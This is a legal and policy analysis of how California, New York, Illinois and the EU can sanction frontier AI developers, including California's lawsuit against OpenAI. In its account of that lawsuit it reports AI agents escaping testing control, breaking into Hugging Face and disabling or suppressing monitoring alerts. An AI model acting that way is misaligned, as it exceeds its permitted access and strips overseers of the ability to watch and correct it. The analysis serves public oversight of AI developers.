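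The right to sue is limited and varies by jurisdiction. California's Unfair Competition Law might allow private suits, but New York's RAISE Act creates no private right of action. In the EU, the AI Act is among the laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce in national courts when a breach harms consumers collectively. But the Act also gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, so a developer would argue that national courts have no role. A court would probably have to settle this before consumer groups could rely on their power to sue.

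The US Clean Water Act of 1972 shows what a fuller right could look like. People with an affected interest can sue a factory that is violating its discharge permit. They must first give 60 days' notice, which limits the damage a zealous group can do by giving the company time to comply and the regulator a chance to take over the case. They can't sue if the government is already pursuing the violation diligently. Any fine goes to the Treasury, so the plaintiffs don't profit from it.

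Citizen suits under the Clean Water Act are practical because factories have to measure and publicly report their own discharges, and a group can compare the figures with the limits in the permit. Frontier developers' frameworks rarely include such figures for outsiders to check. A similar right to sue developers would achieve little unless they also had to publish definite limits and the results of testing against them.

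## What California can do to a company that breaks its framework

SB 53 gives California one sanction for a company that breaks its safety framework, a fine of up to $1 million. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state sued under much older laws that apply to any business. A court can use those laws to change how OpenAI works, but such cases are slow and hard to predict.

### The penalty in SB 53

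A large developer faces a penalty for four kinds of violation: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to follow its own framework. The amount can't exceed $1 million per violation and is "dependent upon the severity of the violation" (wording reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, 2025). Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

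The Act doesn't specify how to measure severity. A judge would probably consider how much danger the breach created, and perhaps whether it was deliberate. The Act also doesn't mention cooperation or past record, so the maximum penalty for a company's fifth breach is the same as for its first. The Attorney General can still seek a smaller penalty from a cooperative company, or not sue at all.

According to the full text published by AGORA, SB 53 has no provision for stopping a deployment or inspecting a developer. Its whistleblower section provides for injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it, but the law provides for none against a developer that ignores its framework. A judge could therefore use SB 53 to protect an engineer who reported a skipped safety test, but not to make the company run the test.

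A civil fine is the third of six levels in Ayres and Braithwaite's example of an enforcement pyramid. The Attorney General can use the two levels below it, persuasion and warning letters, without a special law. SB 53 doesn't provide for the three above it, which are prosecution, licence suspension and licence revocation. California doesn't license frontier developers, so it has no licence to suspend or revoke.

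The fine is also tiny for the largest companies. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to about $1 million every eight minutes.

### What counts as one violation

SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations. Suppose a developer skips a test that its framework promises, and its staff then use the untested model for 30 days on 200 projects. The maximum penalty depends heavily on the method of counting:

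| What counts as a violation | Maximum penalty | Time for Anthropic to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| The skipped test | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Each day of use | $30 million | 4 hours |
| Each project | $200 million | 26 hours |

Only the last method comes close to deterring a breach that would gain the company $100 million and has a 50% chance of being punished.

The developer would argue that the skipped test is a single violation, because legislators who want each day to count as a separate violation usually write that into the law. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, does this for each day a company disobeys an injunction. The state could reply that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, and that California judges have often had to decide for themselves how to count violations. In 2017, an appeals court upheld about $6.8 million in penalties against the online retailer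 Overstock for misleading price comparisons. The trial judge had calculated those penalties by the day.

Penalties for misleading statements can add up much faster. In 2022 another California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The law allowed at most $2,500 per violation, and the company had to pay $1,250 for each of about 240,000 deceptive communications, such as brochures. A developer that skips a test and keeps telling customers it follows its framework may risk more from the statements than from the skipped test. But SB 53 penalises a company that "makes a statement", so the developer could argue that a blog post is one violation however many people read it.

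Even if a court counted many violations, the total penalty might still be small, because the judge must match each penalty to the severity of the violation and both the state and federal constitutions prohibit excessive fines. A developer's exposure could exceed $1 million, but the Attorney General can't credibly threaten $200 million.

### The stronger sanctions in SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. The bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to have the ability to shut a model down fully and promptly before they began training it, and to give the Attorney General access to their safety protocols.

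SB 1047 capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If the computing power cost $500 million, the state could have asked for up to $50 million the first time and $150 million the next. The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could have asked for an injunction, which would have let a court stop a release before anyone was hurt.

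SB 1047 was weaker than SB 53 in one respect, because its large fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that ignored its own protocol without causing any of these might have faced an injunction but no fine, whereas SB 53 lets the state fine it. A law with both sets of sanctions would have come closer to an enforcement pyramid than either bill did.

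Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly to which models SB 1047 covered, not to the size of the fines. He argued that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. This is a reason to regulate different models, but it doesn't explain why SB 53's penalty for the models it covers should be so small.

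### From the investigation to the lawsuit

In September 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). At the end of that month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). He sued OpenAI on November 16, almost four months after the company had disclosed its part in the intrusion.

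The opening page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. "Abatement" in the title means removing the nuisance.

The state alleges in its introduction that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but doesn't name OpenAI's safety framework there. The state could still use SB 53 in the case by arguing that breaking the framework was an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and asking for the injunction that SB 53 itself doesn't provide.

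The state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it ran experimental models under strict control, with constant oversight and in secure environments. According to the state, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing, and ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state argues that these experiments endanger anything connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against them.

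Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Those profits would be hard to calculate, because OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype that did most of the hacking. Taking profits away also wouldn't deter a company that expects to escape punishment half the time, because a breach that gains it $100 million would still leave it $50 million ahead on average.

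OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the intrusion. The argument that other labs share the problem answers the nuisance claim better than the deception claim, since a company can have the same technical problems as its rivals and still mislead people about its own controls. To support that argument, OpenAI might point to testimony by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state could answer that following common industry practice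 doesn't excuse a company for being careless.

The state and OpenAI also disagree about how the company responded to the investigation. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively. If the state is right, Bonta did roughly what responsive regulation recommends, asking for cooperation first and taking stronger action when he didn't get it. The lawsuit also gives the state a better way to get information, because its lawyers can now question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask a judge to order the company to produce documents.

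Another event may fit SB 53 better than the intrusion does. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because this didn't happen in a test, it may count as deception of the developer, the one kind of critical safety incident that doesn't require harm. If so, OpenAI had 15 days after discovering it to file a report. These reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. The maximum fine for failing to report would again be $1 million.

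### The agreement on OpenAI's restructuring

California had more leverage over OpenAI in 2025 than SB 53 gives it over any developer. OpenAI began as a charity, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, supervises the assets of charities. When OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, Bonta could have gone to court to stop it. If OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year, SoftBank, one of its main investors, could have cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion. That loss would have been 20,000 times the maximum fine under SB 53.

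Bonta allowed OpenAI's restructuring in return for a binding agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The committee can halt a release and belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company.

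This resembles ratification more than anything in SB 53 does. An official who could have refused what the company wanted used that power to get safety commitments that the company can't withdraw by rewriting its framework. But the power to halt releases is less useful for models that OpenAI tests and never releases, and the danger in the July intrusion came from testing.

The agreement doesn't bind other developers, and Bonta has no similar way to get one from them. Anthropic, Google and Meta didn't begin as charities, so they don't need his consent to reorganise. Even with OpenAI, most of his leverage came from being able to hold up the restructuring, which he can't do again. He can still sue to enforce the agreement.

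### Whether a court order could serve as the top of the pyramid

An injunction under the Unfair Competition Law can require much more of a company than a fine under SB 53. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests from the internet, keep monitoring switched on and pay for an outside inspector, and could stop a particular kind of test until OpenAI met those conditions. The civil penalties for disobeying the order would be at most $6,000 per violation or per day, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But the judge could also hold people in contempt, and jail someone who refused to comply until they did.

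SB 53 leaves room for this, because it states that its duties add to those in other laws and that it doesn't limit existing remedies. These provisions weaken the argument that the legislature chose disclosure instead of stronger controls. A developer could make that argument against the state or against Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits that sued OpenAI and four more developers on November 12.

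The Attorney General is also in a stronger position than the nonprofits, because he doesn't have to show that he lost money or property. For the deception claim, he has to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, not that they fooled anyone. It also helps him that those statements are on the public record. But winning on deception alone might not make the tests any safer, because OpenAI could comply by describing its controls more modestly, and other developers might learn to promise less. To change the tests, the state probably needs to win its nuisance claim or persuade the judge that the testing itself was an unlawful or unfair practice.

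Nuisance law is less certain here. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls it an unusual approach in a case about a chatbot. California courts have ruled both for and against nuisance claims over other products. In 2017 an appeals court held that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 a trial judge rejected nuisance claims by several local governments against four makers of opioid painkillers. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous resembles the lead paint case. But lead paint was already in many homes by then, whereas much of the danger from OpenAI's tests lies in attacks that haven't happened. A judge might reasonably want to prevent those attacks, but would have to decide how likely they are.

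Cases like these can take many years. Local governments began the lead paint case in 2000, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. A frontier developer could replace its models dozens of times in that time.

A preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues, can come much sooner. In May 2020 California's Attorney General and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as independent contractors. Three months later a judge ordered the companies to treat the drivers as employees. The companies threatened to suspend their services in the state, and an appeals court put the order on hold while it considered the case, then upheld it in October. In November, before the order had taken effect, voters approved a ballot measure, funded by the companies, that kept the drivers as contractors.

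The Uber and Lyft case is encouraging for anyone who wants courts to act quickly, but it also shows how a large company can escape an order that threatens its business. Millions of people used the two services, and many had reason to care if they closed. An order that shut down ChatGPT would probably meet similar resistance. An order that stopped OpenAI from testing hacking models without proper isolation would affect few customers, so a judge could issue it more easily and OpenAI would have more trouble turning the public against it.

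The legislature could improve the state's chances of getting an injunction by adding a clause to SB 53 that allows one. Under a 1983 decision of the California Supreme Court, when a government is likely to win under a law that specifically allows injunctions, the judge starts by presuming that waiting would hurt the public more than the order would hurt the defendant. The Attorney General can already claim this advantage under the Unfair Competition Law, but the new clause would simplify his case because he would need to show only that the developer was probably breaking its framework, not that its testing was unfair or a nuisance.

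For now, general law gives California a possible sanction for the top of the pyramid, but not one that the Attorney General can rely on. A developer has to take the threat of a lawsuit seriously, because a judge could order almost anything that would prevent the unlawful practice. But it can also hope to delay the case, win it or settle cheaply. Neither side knows what a court would do, so the Attorney General can't reliably tell a company what will happen if it doesn't cooperate.

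It may also discourage openness. The state used OpenAI's admission about the 80 losses of control against it, so another developer might count less carefully or admit less. But the state also blames OpenAI for withholding information, which gives developers a reason to answer the next subpoena properly. Which lesson they learn may depend on the outcome. If Bonta offers a better settlement to companies that report problems early, developers will have a reason to be open.

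### The missing middle steps

California officials can do little to a frontier developer without going to court. Even a fine, which can be up to $1 million, requires a civil action. A subpoena can get information, but if the company resists, the Attorney General has to ask a judge to enforce it.

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, has many more options. Its inspectors can visit a workplace, issue citations and propose fines. If a machine poses an imminent danger, an inspector can attach a notice that bars anyone from using it until the employer has fixed it. The employer can demand a hearing within 24 hours. With a similar power over frontier developers, a regulator could stop one unsafe test without closing the company or waiting for a trial. This power would also answer Baldwin and Black's objection that a regulator shouldn't start with persuasion and escalate gradually when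 the danger is catastrophic.

A settlement could add some of these steps in the OpenAI case. Bonta could drop the demand for profits if OpenAI accepted regular outside inspections, with agreed penalties for each failure. But OpenAI would have to consent, and the arrangement would apply only to OpenAI, so developers that had never been sued would still have no inspectors.

### Staff and expertise

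The middle steps of the pyramid also need people who can tell an unsafe test from a safe one. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, which is a reasonable team for one lawsuit but little evidence of the office's technical knowledge. The American Bazaar reported that Bonta has been building up AI expertise. According to The Criterion AI, legislators were also considering a bill that would require his office to have an AI expertise program.

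The Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for and responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 doesn't require the office to hire AI specialists to review the incident reports it receives, and doesn't set aside money for them.

The Attorney General can hire outside experts for a trial, so he needn't lose a case because his office is short of technical staff. The shortage matters more before any case begins, when somebody has to read a confidential summary, notice that a developer's safeguards don't match its framework and ask the right questions. SB 53 doesn't clearly give that job to either the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services.

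## New York's RAISE Act and how its sanctions were reduced

New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger law than California's. The RAISE Act that both houses approved on June 12, 2025 allowed fines of up to $30 million, banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and let a judge order a developer to comply. The version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 caps fines at $3 million and omits the ban and the court orders. But it creates a permanent state office to deal with frontier developers, which the first version didn't.

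### How a governor changes a bill after signing it

A New York governor can sign or veto a bill but can't rewrite it, except to strike out spending items. Once the legislature delivers a bill, the governor normally has ten days to decide, not counting Sundays. Legislative leaders often delay delivery for months while their staff negotiate with the governor's. Plural's *S 6953* (2025), a record of the RAISE Act's progress, shows that Governor Kathy Hochul received the bill on December 9, almost six months after the legislature passed it. She signed it ten days later.

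A governor who wants changes to a bill can offer to sign it if lawmakers promise to pass a chapter amendment when they return in January. The name comes from the chapter number New York gives each new law. Lawmakers usually prefer this arrangement to a veto, which would make them start again. They can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but last did so in 2006.

The promise has no legal force, so lawmakers could have left the RAISE Act as it was once Hochul had signed it. But they would soon need her signature on other bills, so both sides were in the kind of repeated game that Scholz described. Such deals are common. The New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026) lists two chapter amendments that Hochul signed at about the same time, one for the RAISE Act and one for a law on unfair business practices.

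*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reported that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 8, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The law firm Alston & Bird gave the original Act's effective date as March 19, so the stronger law was apparently in force for eight days, at least on paper. The amendment then postponed the whole Act to January 2027.

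### The two versions compared

The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill lawmakers passed in June, with the chapter amendment the Senate published.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for each later violation | $30 million | $3 million |
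| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Court orders against a developer | Yes | None in the Act |
| Companies covered | Those that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power for such training | All that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but the framework duty and these fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
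| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Effective date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The amendment kept the rule that the 72-hour reporting period can start once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. But it weakened incident reporting by narrowing the list of events developers must report.

The change from a spending test to a revenue test mostly helps young companies. A start-up that had raised $2 billion, spent half of it on training and sold almost nothing would have had every duty in the June bill. Under the amended Act, it must report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it does not need a safety framework. The amended Act also omits the June bill's rule covering some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing power for the smaller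 model cost more than $5 million.

Some of the deleted clauses would have helped an enforcer prove a breach. Developers would have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They would also have had to show the Attorney General their full safety protocol on request, redacting only what federal law required them to withhold.

The amendment did make the law stricter in a few places. The June bill covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did $1 billion in damage. The amended Act lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 people and requires reports about risks from models that a company uses only internally.

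### How much the smaller fines matter

The amendments cut the fines by 90%, but even the original fines were too small to deter a very profitable breach. In the earlier example, a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a promised test and has a 50% chance of being punished. Its expected fine under the June bill would have been $5 million for a first violation and $15 million for a later one. Under the amended Act, it is $500,000 for a first violation and $1.5 million for a later one.

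The higher maximum for later violations could matter more than it seems, because the Act doesn't define "subsequent violation". The term might mean a second violation in the same lawsuit, or only one that a company commits after a court has punished it for the first. Suppose a developer uses an untested model for 30 days and a judge counts each day as a violation. The maximum is $88 million if every day after the first is "subsequent", and $30 million, the same as in California, if none is. Under the June bill, the higher figure could have been $880 million, though a court would probably have found that excessive.

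Higher penalties for repeated violations are at least a small step towards an enforcement pyramid, since a company's record affects its next penalty. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, Hochul preferred a flat $1 million penalty instead.

### The argument over the ban

When she signed the bill, Hochul objected in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also wanted to match California. In a press release quoted by LexBlog, she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

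Both reasons have some force when applied to the ban on risky releases. A developer couldn't be sure before a release whether a judge would later call the risk unreasonable. Developers also tend to release a model across the whole country at once, so a New York judge who stopped a release might have stopped it nationwide, unless the company could exclude users in New York. Matching California's definitions and deadlines would save developers from writing two frameworks for the same models and leave their safety staff more time for safety work.

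State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill, compared its safeguards to seat belts and airbags when it passed the Senate (Gounardes (2025)). The comparison is helpful because a carmaker can't escape responsibility for a dangerous car by writing a modest safety policy, and a developer couldn't have avoided the bill's ban by weakening its framework. Courts judge whether people acted reasonably in every negligence case without a detailed rule for each situation, but under the ban a judge would have had to estimate the risk of a disaster that had never happened.

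The case for matching California is much weaker for sanctions. A company can follow one set of rules in two states even if one state's fines are ten times the other's. New York could also have dropped the ban and still let a judge order a developer to follow its own framework. That would have added no new duty, would not have conflicted with California's law, and would have given the Attorney General a better sanction than a $1 million fine.

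The ban would have been harder to use than its wording suggests. Developers had to send the state their safety protocols, but they didn't have to report each release or submit their test results. The Attorney General might therefore have learned of a dangerous model only when the public did, and could then have asked a judge to order its withdrawal. The ban also exempted models that a company was using only for training or evaluation, so it would not have stopped the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

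But Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a severe sanction can work without being used. A developer about to launch an important model would have had good reason to answer the Attorney General's questions if the alternative was a hearing that might delay the launch, but the amended Act gives it much less reason to do so.

### Whether New York could still get a court order

Like SB 53, the amended Act preserves remedies under other laws. The most useful of these is probably section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which lets the Attorney General ask a judge to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality by a business. Attorney General Letitia James used it against Donald Trump's company. In August 2025 an appeals court threw out a penalty of about half a billion dollars in that case as excessive, but left court-ordered restrictions on the business in place.

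Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law covers repeated illegal acts, so it seems to apply to a developer that kept breaking its framework. The developer would reply that lawmakers deliberately removed court orders from the RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James could answer that the same lawmakers chose to preserve existing remedies. A single skipped test would be a harder case, although section 63(12) also covers an illegal act that affects more than one person.

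New York's Attorney General therefore has the same kind of uncertain route to a court order as California's.

### The new office in the Department of Financial Services

The June bill gave all enforcement to the Attorney General and required copies of reports to go to the state's homeland security division. The amendment added a dedicated office, DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

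DIGIT receives incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and the disclosure statements that large developers must file. It must publish a list of the developers that have filed statements. It can write rules to carry out the Act, and from January 2028 it must report each year on frontier model safety and recommend any changes to the law. The incident figures in those reports will be anonymous, so DIGIT can't use them to shame a particular company.

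The department divides DIGIT's operating costs among developers in "pro rata shares", a phrase the Act doesn't explain. If DIGIT cost $6 million a year and six developers paid equal amounts, each would owe $1 million, the same as the maximum fine for a first violation. The fees protect DIGIT from budget cuts. Because developers can't choose their regulator, DIGIT has less reason to please them than a private auditor would.

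New York's law also closes a gap in California's by clearly allowing DIGIT to pass on summaries of internal risks as well as incident reports. DIGIT must consider sending both to James's office. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to submit its summaries less often than every three months.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests sharing confidential AI reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This could be particularly useful to states with no AI office, although sharing a report that contains little information would not make it more informative.

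### Does DIGIT make repeated dealings possible?

In Scholz's account, a regulator has to deal with the same company repeatedly, find out what it did last time and treat it accordingly. DIGIT is well placed to do the first, because quarterly summaries and disclosure statements that companies renew at least every two years will bring it into regular contact with a small number of developers. Its staff could learn which companies answer frankly and which need follow-up.

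DIGIT will find it harder to establish what a company did, because the Act gives it no power to inspect developers' offices or test their models. It can require more reporting, but it would still depend mainly on what companies chose to write.

The biggest weakness is that DIGIT can't punish a company for breaking its own framework, because only the Attorney General can sue for that. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer that fails to file a statement, files a false one or doesn't pay its share of the costs. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets the fine for a missing or false statement at $1,000 a day. A full year of such fines would equal less than three minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate.

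The officials who know a developer best will therefore have to persuade another agency to act. That can work if the two agencies talk often and the Attorney General usually follows up. If she rarely does, developers will learn that DIGIT's warnings seldom lead to enforcement.

### Why the department can't treat developers like banks

The Department of Financial Services can use the sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid against banks. It can refuse, suspend or revoke a bank's licence, and in March 2023 it closed Signature Bank after a run by depositors. Alston & Bird notes that the RAISE Act gives the department direct authority over large AI developers, including those outside finance. That authority does not necessarily include the power to close a developer.

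The New York Department of Financial Services can't license frontier AI developers, because its licensing powers come from laws about particular financial businesses. The RAISE Act doesn't extend those powers and contains nothing like a licence application. The legislature has continued to add licensing powers one at a time. In May 2025 it created a licence for "buy now, pay later" lenders. Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* describes the proposed rules for those lenders, which cover applications, capital and fees. In December 2025 the legislature gave the department new penalties for people who carry out certain financial activities without a licence, according to Orrick's *New York enacts law adding civil penalties for unlicensed acts* (2025).

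The registration rule comes closest to a licensing requirement, but a developer satisfies it by filing the right information and paying its share of the costs. The Act doesn't let DIGIT reject a statement because the company's safety work is poor, or cancel one after a serious breach.

DIGIT could try to change this by rule, for example by making a statement valid only if DIGIT approved the developer's framework, but a court would probably strike such a rule down. In 2014 New York's highest court rejected New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected lawmakers, and turning a filing requirement into a licence would be at least as big a choice.

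The department has some indirect influence over developers. It has urged banks and insurers to keep up with new cyber threats, and cited the launch of powerful AI models as a reason to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. A developer that wants banks as customers may therefore have to answer their questions about safety. But this influence depends on how much the developer sells to banks, and it concerns risks to the banks more than risks to the public.

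### Staff and rules so far

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire on September 21, 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Marc Gilman would be deputy director and oversee the law's introduction. Gilman is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company. His experience is useful for checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but DIGIT will also need people who can judge the results of a test for biological weapons knowledge.

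Companies have been able to register since November 10, when DIGIT opened its online portal, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). DIGIT doesn't appear to have proposed any rules yet. Detailed rules could take a while, judging by the department's rules for "buy now, pay later" lenders, which it formally proposed in July 2026, 14 months after the legislature passed the law covering those lenders. The RAISE Act itself sets out developers' main duties, so DIGIT can start without rules, but it can't demand full frameworks until the rules are in place.

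On November 17, Attorney General James announced a unit in her office called ASSET, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and advise the office's other investigators. Its head, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel in the division that handles economic cases. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists the unit's other subjects, which include privacy, online scams, chatbots and intimate images. Those subjects will produce complaints from identifiable victims, so the unit may give frontier developers less attention until something goes badly wrong.

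A state research centre that Hochul announced in November could be a third source of expertise. Its researchers will study whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them into producing dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). They could help DIGIT understand what developers report, but the RAISE Act gives them no right to examine unreleased models.

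The law may change again soon. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* that Hochul plans to make AI regulation a major part of her next State of the State address. In September she suggested that the state could look into a "kill switch" for shutting down a model. SB 1047 would have required developers to have one. A kill switch would make a shutdown easier to carry out, but New York would still need to give someone the power to order it.

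### What Illinois adds

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act has the same maximum fines as New York's law. Only the Illinois Attorney General can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Act's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe Illinois as the first state to require one in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

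Illinois's audits fill part of the gap near the base of the enforcement pyramid. In California and New York, an enforcer may have no reason to look at a developer until there is an incident or a complaint. In Illinois, an auditor will check every large developer each year, including those that seem to be behaving well. A company that knows someone will examine its records has more reason to keep its promises, and an auditor can point out a failure while it is still easy to correct.

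But better detection doesn't make up for small fines. Even if all three states punished the skipped test in the earlier example, the combined maximum fine would be $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one, assuming each court counted the skipped test as a single violation.

The Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers won't have to write frameworks or hire auditors until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California may soon follow. In September its governor ordered officials to speed up work on a system for independent safety audits, according to StateScoop.

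New York could copy the audit requirement and still keep to a common standard, because a developer could give one auditor's report to several states. The three states could also jointly threaten to bar a developer from their markets, a much harsher sanction than a fine. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026), so few developers could withstand losing access to all of them. But none of the three laws lets an agency suspend a developer for breaking its own framework.

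## The European Commission's powers over AI models

The European Commission can order a company to take an AI model off the EU market, which no agency can do under the AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026, as 高 explains. It can now respond to a company with anything from talks to a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover.

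### From talks to fines

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Protection for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Before it requests information, access or measures | Talks bind nobody |
| Request for information (Article 91) | To check compliance, or to help the scientific panel | The request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | If the information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk | The request for access must give reasons, and the company can object to an outside expert |
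| Measures, including withdrawal (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Normally at least 10 working days to respond first |
| Fine (Article 101) | If the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Preliminary findings, access to the file and at least 21 days to reply |

The Act doesn't define structured dialogue, and the Commission can skip it. Until its new powers began in August 2026, though, the Commission could only talk to companies. Earlier that year, it wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The Decoder reported that after four or five meetings, the talks with Anthropic had moved more slowly than those with OpenAI, which had approached the Commission on its own initiative. The Commission then used its future powers to strengthen its position in the talks. According to IAPP, a spokesperson said that once those powers began,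 officials would make sure they got access to Mythos if they needed it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials can request the documents a company must keep and anything else they need to check compliance. The company must answer, and remains responsible if its lawyers send something misleading. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing is itself punishable. In practice, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission may send a second request before any possible fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

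The AI Office must consult the member states' AI Board before it evaluates a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets officials demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and the computers that host it. Officials can also make the company stop logging their activity. A company might use those logs to learn how to pass the next evaluation, but they might also be the only record of someone copying the weights. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, had asked for stronger protection of models' security and companies' rights of defence in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026).

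Article 93 refers to "requests" for measures, but a company that ignores one can be fined. There are three kinds:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

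The first kind of power in Article 93 oddly doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. If a developer's security were too weak, the Commission couldn't simply tell the developer to comply with Article 55. It would have to either evaluate the model first, restrict it, negotiate a commitment or fine the company.

A company can challenge a binding decision at the EU's General Court within two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Suing doesn't suspend the decision, but judges can suspend it while the case continues. In cases about fines, they can also lower or raise the amount. An information request may be harder to challenge. The Commission called its first ones "simple" requests, a term from EU competition law. Under that law, companies don't have to answer simple requests, so they can't sue over them.

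### What a fine or a withdrawal would cost

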